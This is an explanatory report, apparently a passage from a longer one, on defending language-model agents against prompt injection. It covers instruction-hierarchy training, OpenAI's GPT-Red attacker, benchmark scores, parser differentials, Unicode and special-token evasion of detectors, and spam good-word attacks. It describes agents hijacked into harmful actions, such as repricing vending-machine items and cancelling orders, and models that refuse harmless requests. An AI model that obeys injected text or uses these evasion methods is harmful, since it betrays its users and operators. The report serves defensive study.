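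The researchers then reversed the reward and trained a GPT-5 model, with its guardrails removed, to attack GPT-5-Mini-R, whose weights stayed fixed. Few of the attacks succeeded at first, but the success rate rose steadily as the attacker trained. GPT-5-Mini-R had learned to resist the attacks a frozen attacker could find in a limited number of tries, but the newly trained attacker found more that worked.

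### The price in helpfulness

Training had little effect on measured ability. The score on graduate-level science questions stayed at 0.83, and the score on a mathematics competition rose from 0.93 to 0.94. But the chat win rate fell by five points, and a measure of whether users like the style of the answers dropped from 0.46 to 0.40. The office worker would get slightly worse summaries every day in exchange for protection against rare attacks.

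The downside would have been larger without the tasks that penalize refusal. Guo and colleagues repeated the training without some of the task families. The scores below are averages, and higher is better in every column. The third column shows how often the model carries out harmless requests that look forbidden.

| Training tasks | Robustness | Avoids needless refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
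| All four families | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| Without the anti-refusal tasks | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
| Without anti-refusal and single-rule tasks | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

Dropping the anti-refusal tasks from training raised the model's robustness and safety scores but lowered its helpfulness score from 0.773 to 0.613. A developer who compared only robustness and safety would have picked the worse model. Spam filters involve the same trade-off between missing spam and losing legitimate mail, but here the developer sets the balance by choosing the training tasks.

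The refusals seem to have come from the single-rule tasks. When the researchers also removed those tasks, helpfulness recovered to 0.751 (last row). Many of them have the form "never reveal this" or "never say that", and a model can pass them by refusing everything.

Guo and colleagues also tested simple additions that developers commonly put around models. One repeats the higher-ranked instruction after the untrusted text. Another has a second model rewrite the answer to follow the hierarchy better. Both made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. With GPT-5-Mini-R, some additions improved robustness a little but reduced capability more than they had in the original model, and others reduced both. Developers who upgrade to a more resistant model may therefore get better results by removing workarounds written for the old one.

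### Conflicts that still fail

OpenAI has a set of long conversations in which people tried to turn one rank's instructions against another's. The results differ by pair.

| Conflict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Training didn't improve the score on conflicts between system and developer messages at all. GPT-5-Mini-R scored 0.86, its lowest result on any of the hierarchy and injection benchmarks. This may be because both messages normally come from parties the model should obey, so a developer's instruction has few of the features typical of an attack. Some of the 14% of answers marked as failures may also have been correct but wrongly graded. OpenAI often used a language model to judge these outside tests, and both of the judge's errors that Guo and colleagues print involve a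 system message and a developer message.

The weakness would matter if the company behind the mail product pasted customers' templates into the developer message. An attacker who controlled a template could then write instructions at the developer level, where this training helped least.

The next-lowest score was 0.89, on handwritten tests from RealGuardrails, an academic set of conflicts between system messages and users. The score was 0.91 on both CyberSecEval 2 and one version of TensorTrust, a collection of attacks from an online game about guarding a password. On these harder sets, the model still followed the wrong instruction in roughly one conflict in ten.

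### GPT-Red and training by self-play

Guo and colleagues ended by asking what would happen if attacker and defender trained at the same time. A few months later, OpenAI trained the two together at large scale. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained with as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from general text.

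GPT-Red learned by self-play against various defending models. Each scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file, and what counts as success. In simplified form, let *s* be 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *t* be 1 if the defender completes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker's reward is *s*, and the defender's is (1 − *s*)*t*. A mail assistant that refused to open any mail would block every emailed attack, but it would get no reward because it wouldn't complete the user's task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

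After this training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6. The company keeps GPT-Red internal because criminals could use it to hijack agents.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Both wrote indirect injections against GPT-5.1 in a copy of a public challenge whose scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. A low success rate for human testers is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, because a stronger attacker may find several times as many weaknesses.

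GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practiced on a simulated version, then used its best attack on the real one. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it at the same price, and canceled another customer's order.

An early version of GPT-Red discovered a direct attack that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", in which the attacker's text imitates the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a text's style can influence a model more than its label does. These attacks reached success rates above 95% on GPT-5.1 but succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all of GPT-Red's direct attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed only 0.05% of the time. The failure rate for one kind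 of attack could still be much higher than this average, and an attacker can choose to use only that kind.

OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capability and no increase in needless refusals, whereas chat quality dropped after IH-Challenge. But self-play keeps revealing new threats. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's red team found injections that copy themselves. In simulated environments, agents that followed these injections also reproduced them in email replies, files and Slack posts, where other agents would read them.

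### Scores in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI now reports indirect attacks separately from direct ones, in which the user tries to override the system or developer message. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal.

| Model | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 0.01% | 0.21% |
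| GPT-6 Sol (October) | 0.01% | 2.87% |

The August figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the September figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Cross gives the October scores as 99.99% and 97.13% of attacks resisted, and takes the second number from the blog CellCog's analysis of OpenAI's system card.

Indirect attacks, the kind the mail assistant faces, succeed much more often than direct ones. More capable models aren't reliably better at resisting them. In August, GPT-5.6 Luna failed on 2.94% of indirect attacks, a lower rate than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, but in October GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-6 Sol.

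In the August and September tests, GPT-Red wrote the attacks, and the indirect rates are averages over single attempts. OpenAI doesn't say whether the product's additional safeguards were on. The main limitation is that GPT-Red, or a model like it, also wrote the practice attacks used to train these models. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.79% is therefore good evidence that it resists the kind of attacker it trained against, but weaker evidence that it would resist one who works differently.

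Older tests had become too easy to be useful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 against known attacks in connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email. GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 0.998. OpenAI dropped the test a month later.

In an outside test, the security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks on GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on. It selected them from its arena, where people compete to hijack agents. For an average scenario, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are far higher than those in OpenAI's own tests, partly because repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds and partly because the attacks come from a different source.

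A model with a high score can also have a weakness in an unusual setting. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task on a computer that had no internet access but did have a simulated message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks but followed the board's instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra also almost always found the board, but it engaged with it in only 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

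In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later system card, notes further progress against indirect injection.

All these scores predate GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, and a new release can be less resistant than the one before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's statement that resistance to jailbreaks had regressed, which led the company to adjust when the models refuse high-risk requests. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get forbidden help, so this doesn't measure resistance to prompt injection, but developers use similar adversarial training against both. The product name also matters when reading a score, because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and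 biology safeguards around it, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

The test most like the mailbox involved "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and handle email, among other work. OpenAI sent them 50,000 simulated emails in 100 runs. A version of GPT-Red wrote 16,600 of these as attacks. It used realistic senders and had information about the agents' tools and the policy on when they must ask the user for confirmation. None of the attacks succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red refined one email at a time based on what the agent did, and failed in all 2,638 valid attempts.

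If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For the two tests, the upper limits are about one in 5,500 and one in 880. The uncertainty is larger than this because all the attacks came from one source and many arrived in the same run. Even a success rate of one in 5,500 would not deter the stranger, who can tolerate far more than 5,500 failures.

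Human testers then posed as coworkers, online marketplaces and other agents. Their attempts to add outsiders to internal meetings or send data from an OpenAI address to a Gmail account all failed. They found cases where a dot handled sensitive information badly or should have asked the user first, and OpenAI changed the confirmation policy in response. The company was still working on known vulnerabilities when it released dots, but it considered them hard enough to exploit that the release was justified.

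## When the filter and the application read the same input differently

If a filter and the program it protects interpret the same input differently, the filter can approve one thing while the program acts on another. Security researchers call this mismatch a parser differential, after the parser, the part of a program that breaks input into meaningful pieces. Better rules don't help, because the filter applies them to its own interpretation of the input, not the program's. A model trained to resist injections should have an advantage here, since it needs no separate filter that could misinterpret the input.

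Suppose a shop's order form has a field called `note`, and the shop's firewall blocks any note containing the word "pineapple". A visitor sends `note=apple&note=pineapple`, which names the field twice. The firewall checks only the first value and lets the request through, but the application keeps the last value and stores "pineapple". The firewall's rule works, since it would have blocked the request if the visitor had sent only `note=pineapple`. Neither program has an obvious bug, because nothing in the request specifies which value counts.

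### What a network monitor can't know

In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) described this problem in network intrusion detection systems, which search copies of passing traffic for signs of an attack. Computers send data in numbered packets, and the receiving machine puts them back in order. The detection system has to do the same before it can search the data, and its result may differ from the receiving machine's.

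Suppose the signature is "cat". In an insertion attack, the sender adds a packet that the monitor accepts but the target machine doesn't, so the monitor assembles "coat" while the target assembles "cat". In an evasion attack, the monitor wrongly rejects a packet that the target accepts, so it might assemble "ct".

Some of these mismatches come from bugs, such as a monitor that doesn't verify checksums. Others are harder to fix. For example, every packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter runs out. A packet can pass the monitor and expire before it reaches the target. The monitor can predict this only if it has a map of the network.

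The filter would also need to know which operating system each machine runs. When two fragments of a packet overlapped and contained different data, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the older data, while Linux and 4.4BSD sometimes replaced it with the newer data. The same fragments could therefore form "cat" on one machine and "cut" on another.

All four commercial systems that Ptacek and Newsham tested were vulnerable to both kinds of attack. Making a monitor stricter doesn't solve the problem, because a stricter monitor accepts fewer packets that the target rejects but also rejects more packets that the target accepts. When the traffic is ambiguous, the monitor needs another source of information about the machines it protects.

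### Attacks that leave the payload alone

A web application firewall can block traffic as well as monitor it, but it still has to interpret each request the same way the application will. Attackers have traditionally disguised the payload, the harmful part of a request, and firewall makers have countered most of the known disguises. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) left the payload untouched and changed the structure around it.

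One of their examples uses multipart encoding, a format for web forms in which a divider string separates the fields. The request's header declares the divider, and an old feature of the standard lets the sender supply it in pieces. The researchers' request declared a decoy divider in the normal way and the real one in pieces. The firewall used the decoy and found only a harmless field. The application joined the pieces, used the real divider and found the payload in a part the firewall had ignored.

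To find such cases automatically, the researchers adapted a fuzzer, a program that generates many varied inputs. It produced 373,670 requests in multipart, JSON and XML formats. The researchers sent these through five firewalls with default settings to small applications built with six web frameworks (seven if Node.js's basic HTTP module is counted separately). All five firewalls had blocked the payloads in ordinary requests.

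A request counted as a bypass only if it passed the firewall and the application then recovered the payload intact. Without the second condition, more than half of all the altered requests could have been wrongly counted as bypasses, because firewalls let through many malformed requests that no application can process.

The researchers then discarded any request that contained more changes than it needed. That left 1,207 unique bypasses: 557 in JSON, 351 in multipart and 299 in XML. Each is specific to one pairing of a firewall with a framework, so the total partly reflects how many pairings they tested. They sorted the bypasses into 24 classes, and the number of classes is a better guide to how many different weaknesses they found.

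Akhavani and colleagues include Amazon's AWS WAF among the bypassed products in their abstract, but in their results they list it as not bypassed and refer to the "lack of successful bypasses against AWS WAF". The vendor responses they report concern only Cloudflare, Google Cloud Armor, Microsoft Azure and ModSecurity, so all 1,207 bypasses come from those four products.

The AWS result supports the view that parsing was the weak point. The researchers ran AWS, Azure and ModSecurity with the same version of the Core Rule Set, and only AWS had no bypasses. But Amazon's own rules were also active, and they may have contributed to that result.

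An attacker can also choose the format that the firewall handles worst. The researchers looked at password-reset pages on 100 popular websites and had to exclude about half, for instance because a CAPTCHA appeared. More than two thirds of the remaining sites used the standard encoding for web forms, and only two used multipart. But when the researchers converted the standard requests to multipart, over 90% of the sites accepted both versions. Although the researchers tested only a few dozen sites and sent them no attacks, the result suggests that a site can be exposed to flaws in a format it never uses.

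Google paid a bounty for the findings, Cloudflare said it was working on a fix, and Microsoft was already replacing the affected rules with a newer set that addresses the problems.

### Rewriting the request before anyone reads it

If a firewall can't predict how an application will interpret an ambiguous request, it can keep such requests from reaching the application. A normalizer does this by rejecting nonstandard input or rewriting it in a standard form. In the shop example, it could refuse any request that names `note` twice, or delete the second value and pass on only `note=apple`. Either way, the firewall and the application could no longer interpret `note` differently. This works better than making a monitor stricter, because the normalizer also changes what the application receives.

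Akhavani and colleagues built a normalizer for multipart requests. It parses each request according to the formal grammar in the internet standards, stores it in a structure that cannot represent malformed or obsolete parts, and writes a new request from that structure. They tested it on 63 bypasses from all 12 multipart classes. The normalizer rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, and Cloudflare's firewall blocked all eight rewritten requests.

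A strict normalizer can block legitimate traffic. A nonstandard request may come from an old app whose programmer made a harmless mistake, and rejecting it would lock out that app's users. Deleting repeated fields would also break forms that send several values under one name, such as a list of ticked boxes. Akhavani and colleagues acknowledge that vendors have to balance security against such needs, but expect little loss of usability. Their evidence for this is thin. They confirmed that the normalizer accepts valid messages from the test suites of three software projects, which doesn't measure how much real traffic breaks the standard.

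### Injection detectors that stop reading early

An injection detector and the main model can differ in the same way, most simply in how much of a document they process. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors that take in 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time. Most of them cut off anything longer. If the stranger's email had a long report attached and the planted line came near the end, the model would process that line but such a detector would not. Ptacek and Newsham call a defense "fail-open" if traffic keeps flowing when the defense stops working, and a detector that truncates its input fails open for everything after the cut.

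The detector can instead process a long document in segments and flag the whole document if any segment looks suspicious. This covers all the text but multiplies the false positives. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless document of *n* segments with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

At *f* = 1%, a document of 20 segments, or about 10,000 tokens, has an 18% chance of a false alarm.

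*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows this trade-off in practice. It tested detectors on long papers, résumés, code changes and email threads, with and without planted instructions. On computer-generated email threads, Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 1% of the harmless threads but missed 98% of the attacks. Its successor, Prompt Guard 2, caught every attack but flagged 95% of the harmless threads. Splitting documents into smaller segments reduced misses but increased false alarms, and no segment size gave a good balance.

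Truncation explains only some of the misses. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), every document with a planted instruction fit within the detectors' 512-token limit. The longest had 206 tokens and the median was 19. The detectors still missed injections because they misjudged text they had processed in full, as a detector weaker than the model it guards may often do.

### Letters that look the same

Two programs can also process individual characters differently. Unicode, the standard catalog of characters, includes a Cyrillic letter that looks just like the Latin "a" and characters that take up no space on the screen. A person won't notice if "cat" is spelled with the Cyrillic letter, but a tokenizer receives a different character and may split the word into different tokens. A detector trained on ordinary spelling may then miss a phrase that the larger model behind it can still interpret.

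Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) measured this on 476 injection prompts in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*. They altered the characters of each prompt in twelve ways and ran the results through five injection detectors.

| Detector | Missed before alteration | Missed after alteration (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0.9% | 88.0% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70.4% |
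| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.1% | 72.0% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 61.7% | 77.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 15.9% | 20.3% |

The two detectors with nearly perfect scores on ordinary text had the largest drops. ProtectAI v2's score dropped only a little, so the weakness isn't inevitable. Hackett and colleagues attribute the differences largely to the detectors' training data.

These figures overstate the danger to some extent, because the researchers didn't rigorously measure whether the altered prompts still worked on the main model. A prompt too garbled to work is harmless, like a malformed web request that passes a firewall but fails in the application. A fair count would include only prompts that both got past the detector and worked on the model.

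### Cleaning text and what it breaks

Developers can normalize text as well as web requests. They delete invisible characters and replace look-alikes with the letters they imitate. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested this on a related kind of tool, detectors of AI-written text. Invisible characters had made one detector misclassify 98.5% of human-written texts as AI-written, and cleaning the text reduced this to 1%. A table of 47 look-alike pairs undid most of the damage from substituted letters. Unicode's much longer official list replaced more of those letters, but it also made four of the nine detectors misclassify more human-written texts.

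Deleting every zero-width character would also damage legitimate text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) points out that some Indian scripts and many emoji depend on these characters, and recommends targeting only the patterns that attackers use. Speed is less of a concern. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of instructions hidden in web pages, Unicode normalization added less than 0.5% to processing time, and a fuller cleanup added 3.1%. Normalization alone reduced successful attacks, and the fuller cleanup reduced them further. But normalization could miss look-alike characters inside blocks of code, where changing a character might break the program.

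Formatting also affects detectors. In Liu's comparison, a detector called PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless README files, mostly because of their tables, badges and links. After Liu removed the markup, it flagged 5.6%. But if a developer cleans only the detector's copy, an instruction hidden in the markup will still reach the model without being checked. The developer has to give the model the cleaned version too, to avoid creating a new parser differential.

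A defense can also treat the mismatch itself as a warning sign. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with its normalized form and raising an alert if suspicious characters have disappeared. It also recommends testing that the detector and the main model handle Unicode the same way. *Broken-Token* (2025) counts characters per token, because a tokenizer breaks disguised text into unusually short pieces.

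*PIShield* (2025) looks for injections in a language model's internal activations. A developer with full access to the application's main model can use that model for detection too, so the detector works from the same tokens as the application, though it can still misclassify them. Developers who rely on a closed model have to use a smaller open one for detection, which brings the mismatch back.

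### One model, one reading

With learned resistance, the model that might obey an injected instruction is also the one that has to resist it, and it does both from the same sequence of tokens. An attacker therefore can't show one version of the text to the defense and another to the model, or place text beyond the defense's length limit but within the model's. Long documents can still weaken the model's resistance, even though the defense and the model read the same text.

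This advantage is real, but it begins only once the text has become tokens. Before that, the harness assembles the messages and the tokenizer converts them, and these two programs can disagree. The harness treats an email as a single piece of data. If the email contains the written form of one of the special tokens that separate messages, the tokenizer may convert it into the real token. The model then receives what looks like the end of the email and the start of a new message, much as the apostrophe in O'Brien ended the quotation in the SQL query. (A harness can also simply give a message the wrong role.)

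*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested the tokenizers of 256 widely downloaded open-weight chat models, whose special tokens are public. All 256 converted typed text into real special tokens. The setting that developers usually recommend as a fix left 56.6% vulnerable because it protects only tokens that the model's publisher has registered as special. Many publishers hadn't registered the tokens that mark tool calls and reasoning.

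Deleting the suspicious text, as StruQ does, closes the gap but damages legitimate content. A programmer who asks an assistant to explain a file of chat templates needs the special-token strings in it left intact. Yang and colleagues instead process message content with a second encoder that cannot produce special tokens. On questions about passages containing such strings, average accuracy was 59.9% with their encoder, 8.5% with no defense and 2.2% with deletion.

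The encoder guarantees that nobody can forge a special token by typing it. A parameterized query gives a similar guarantee, but the encoder's covers much less of the problem. With an ordinary system message, an injected instruction with no fake boundary succeeded 62.4% of the time. Adding a forged user message raised this to 99.9%, and the new encoder reduced it only to 92.8%. Most of the increase came from text that only looked like a boundary, as the work of Ye and colleagues would suggest.

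The encoder helped more when the model already had some resistance. Yang and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the plain injection's success rate to 4.1%, but the forged message still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Adding the encoder reduced the forged message's success rate to 50.0%. In models already trained to separate instructions from data, the encoder added no protection. Forged system messages, however, succeeded more often with the encoder (68.0% of the time instead of 46.9%), because the same text then stayed inside the user's message.

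Checking the model's actions can also reintroduce a second parser. Suppose ordinary code lets the mail assistant send files only to addresses at the worker's company. The code extracts the domain from the address the model writes, and the mail program then interprets the same address. If the two parse an oddly formatted address differently, the check may approve one destination while the mail program sends the files to another. The developer can avoid this by having the mail program use the address the check has already parsed instead of the original text.

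### What the person doesn't see

The worker also reads her email, and what she sees may differ from what the model receives. Liu, Jia and colleagues cite reports that some researchers put instructions for AI reviewers into their manuscripts in white or very small type, asking for high scores. A human reviewer sees an empty margin, but software that extracts the text ignores its color and passes it to the model. Many emails contain both a formatted version and a plain-text version, and the mail program may display one while the harness gives the model the other. Shrinking an image for the model may also change what it appears to show.

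Invisible characters can hide an entire message. *Reverse CAPTCHA* found that models mostly ignored such messages until they had tools, which let them run code to decode the characters. The highest compliance rates, from 69% to 100%, occurred only when the prompt also explained how to decode the text, so they measure whether models can decode it more than how often they would do so unprompted.

A model could resist a hidden instruction just as well as a visible one, because both come from an email. Resisting is harder when the worker has delegated authority. Suppose Ana pastes part of the stranger's message into her own email without noticing a line in white type. The worker reads Ana's email, finds it reasonable and tells the assistant to do what Ana asks. The worker approved only the text she saw, but her request covers the whole email, so the model has some reason to follow the hidden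 line as well. Training the model to rank sources more strictly wouldn't solve this, because it couldn't tell from the ranking which lines the worker could see.

The developer can narrow this gap by making the two versions match. The harness could remove text that a person wouldn't see, though that would also remove useful hidden text, such as the image descriptions that blind readers rely on. Or, before the assistant acts on a message, the harness could show the worker the text the model received. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends a version of this for generated code and database queries, in which software makes invisible characters visible and requires explicit confirmation. A busy worker may not read forty emails twice, so the second view is most useful for the few messages that would lead the assistant to send something out.

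## Adding harmless content to lower a detector's score

A detector can let an attack through even when it processes exactly the same text as the program it protects. Many detectors weigh suspicious features against innocent ones, so an attacker can leave the suspicious part of a message unchanged and add innocent material until the overall score is acceptable, as spammers were doing two decades ago.

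### How a spam filter weighs words

A naive Bayes filter learns from examples how strongly each word indicates spam. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, gave a popular account of the method. His own filter learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and he reported that it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. It gives each word a spam probability

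*p* = (*b*/*B*) / (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*G*),

where *b* and *g* are the number of times the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and *B* and *G* are the number of messages of each kind. Graham doubled *g* to protect legitimate mail. With 4,000 messages of each kind, a word that occurs 40 times in spam and once in legitimate mail gets 40/42, or about 0.95. A word that occurs 10 times in spam and 20 times in legitimate mail gets 10/50, or 0.2.

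The filter then combines the words as if they occurred independently of each other, which is the "naive" part. If spam and legitimate mail are equally likely to begin with, the odds that a message is spam are the product of *p*/(1 − *p*) over its words. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = Σ ln(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)).

Here *P* is the probability that the whole message is spam. Each term is one word's log-odds, which is positive if *p* is above 0.5 and negative if it is below.

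Suppose a message contains three words with a spam probability of 0.95. Each contributes ln 19, or 2.94, for a total of 8.83. Graham's filter treats a message as spam if *P* is above 0.9, which corresponds to a total above ln 9, or 2.20. The spammer then adds words with a probability of 0.2, each of which subtracts 1.39. After four of them the total is 3.29, and the filter still blocks the message. A fifth lowers the total to 1.90, so the filter lets the message through with the three original words unchanged.

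Graham's filter makes it harder to lower the score with harmless words because it counts only the fifteen words whose spam probabilities are furthest from 0.5. If a spam message contains fifteen words at 0.95, adding words at 0.2 has no effect. But the same rule strengthens the effect of extremely innocent words. Adding a word at 0.01 replaces one of the 0.95 words in the count, which lowers the total log-odds by 2.94 + 4.60 = 7.54. Six such words would get the message through, whereas a filter that counted every word would require ten.

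Graham expected spammers to have trouble finding these words, because each user's filter learns from that user's own mail. He often received email about the programming language Lisp and had never received spam that mentioned it, so "Lisp" worked almost like a password. One spam got through because it happened to mention Perl, Python and the name of a friend. Graham adds in *Plan for Spam FAQ* that his article about spam passed his own filter with the lowest possible score, because its innocent words crowded out the many spam words it quoted. Personal vocabulary is a good defense against someone who mails millions of strangers, but a weaker one against someone who targets a single company and can learn its vocabulary from its website.

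### Good-word attacks

Large email providers often train one filter for everybody, so a spammer can look for words that help spam reach all of their users. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words that takes. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. Both filters add up word weights, but maximum entropy training chooses the weights that best separate spam from legitimate mail. They set both filters to flag 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that partly reflects users' labeling mistakes. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through and, in parentheses, how many test messages the attacker has to send first.

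| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| From public text, without testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had used them so often. Adding common English words helped, but it took more than 800. An attacker without access to the filter did best with words that appeared much more often in ordinary writing, such as news articles, than in spam.

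The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes under normal conditions, but adding nine well-chosen words defeated it half the time. It gave some words much larger weights, which improved its accuracy but also made the words it most strongly associated with legitimate mail more useful to an attacker. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor predictor of how well it would withstand this attack.

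With the best words, the attack made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter 99.9% less. Lowd and Meek then added disguised spam to the training data, gave it extra weight and retrained the filters. Both went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack, because words that spammers overuse stop being evidence of legitimate mail. The test after retraining apparently used the same word lists, so it doesn't show how the retrained filters would handle new ones. Lowd and Meek assumed, and hoped, that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

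### A video game and an antivirus product

The same weakness turned up in Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. In *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the Australian security company Skylight Cyber reports adding text from a popular video game to 384 malicious files. The added text didn't affect how the programs ran, but Cylance's verdict changed from malicious to harmless for 340 of them (88.54%). On a scale from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless), the score of a password-stealing tool rose from −852 to 999.

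The product converted each file into 7,000 numbers, many of which depended on the text inside the file. An attacker can easily add text to a program, but it is hard to change the program's structure without breaking it. Cylance had also put the game on a list of exceptions, probably because the model had wrongly flagged it. Skylight suspected that Cylance had then retrained the model to classify the game correctly, which made the model treat the game's text as strong evidence that a file was harmless. If so, the retraining let attackers hide malware by adding the game's text to it.

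Cylance denied that the bypass was universal and said it worked only in limited circumstances. Within days it announced a fix that added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the bypass worked 50% of the time in the company's own tests. The center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, considered the attacker's effort low at either rate. It did not expect an easy solution, because the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering.

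Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, made a similar point in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. He said Cylance could quickly blacklist the known text, but attackers would easily get around that. A real fix would require choosing different features, relying much less on text and retraining the model. In September 2019, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

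### Detectors whose score cannot fall

A more principled defense is a detector whose score never falls when someone adds content. Such a detector is called monotonic. If *x* is a file or message, *a* is anything added to it and *f* is the detector's score, then

*f*(*x* with *a*) ≥ *f*(*x*).

In a filter that adds up word weights, prohibiting negative weights is enough to stop good words from lowering the score. In the spam example, the five good words would then have zero weight, and the total would stay at 8.83 no matter how many the spammer added.

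The drawback of a monotonic filter is that harmless words can't help legitimate senders either. Suppose a client's email contains the same three suspicious words as the spam, and a dozen words typical of the office. An ordinary filter can let it through because of the office words, while a monotonic one gives it the same score as the spam. The administrator has to choose between blocking the client and setting a higher threshold that misses more spam.

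Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested spam filters against an attacker who knew every weight in the filter. The attacker got every spam message past the ordinary filters by adding seven words in one collection of email and four in another. No added words worked against versions restricted to non-negative weights, but these were less accurate when nobody was attacking.

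| Detector | Ordinary accuracy | Non-negative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, 2006 collection | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam, 2007 collection | 99.7% | 93.6% |
| Malware, neural network | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Malware, short byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% |

The malware detectors lost accuracy mainly by missing more malware, not by flagging more harmless files. The neural network's catch rate fell from 97.2% to 88.8%. Fleshman and colleagues consider this acceptable because antivirus makers would generally rather miss a malicious file than raise a false alarm.

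Still, 0.6% of malicious files evaded the non-negative network. The network had learned to score the filler that pads out short files as slightly suspicious, so an attacker could lower the total by adding content that replaced the filler.

Microsoft put monotonic models into its Defender antivirus product and called them key to preventing attacks like the one with the game's text.

Researchers have since reduced this drawback but not eliminated it. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) attributes the weakness to adding features together, which lets harmless features cancel malicious ones. The paper's Android malware detector, MalSets, converts each feature of an app into a list of 200 numbers and keeps the largest value in each position across the lists. More features can raise these maximums but can't lower them. The last step combines the maximums using non-negative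 weights.

Both parts are necessary. When the model kept the maximums but allowed negative weights in the last step, an attacker who knew the model could still disguise 96.5% of the malware it had detected. The attacker couldn't erase the evidence of malice but could raise other values that counted toward a harmless verdict. With non-negative weights, none of the five attacks succeeded, even when the attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps.

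The researchers measured the loss in performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are real. Making the detector monotonic reduced its score from 48.1 to 38.4, about 20%. Three other monotonic detectors lost between 23% and 65%. When the attacker disguised all the malware and the detectors were retrained every month on some of the results, MalSets still scored 38.4 and moved ahead of the best non-monotonic detector, which scored 36.7. Whether a monotonic detector is the better choice therefore depends on how often attackers disguise their files.

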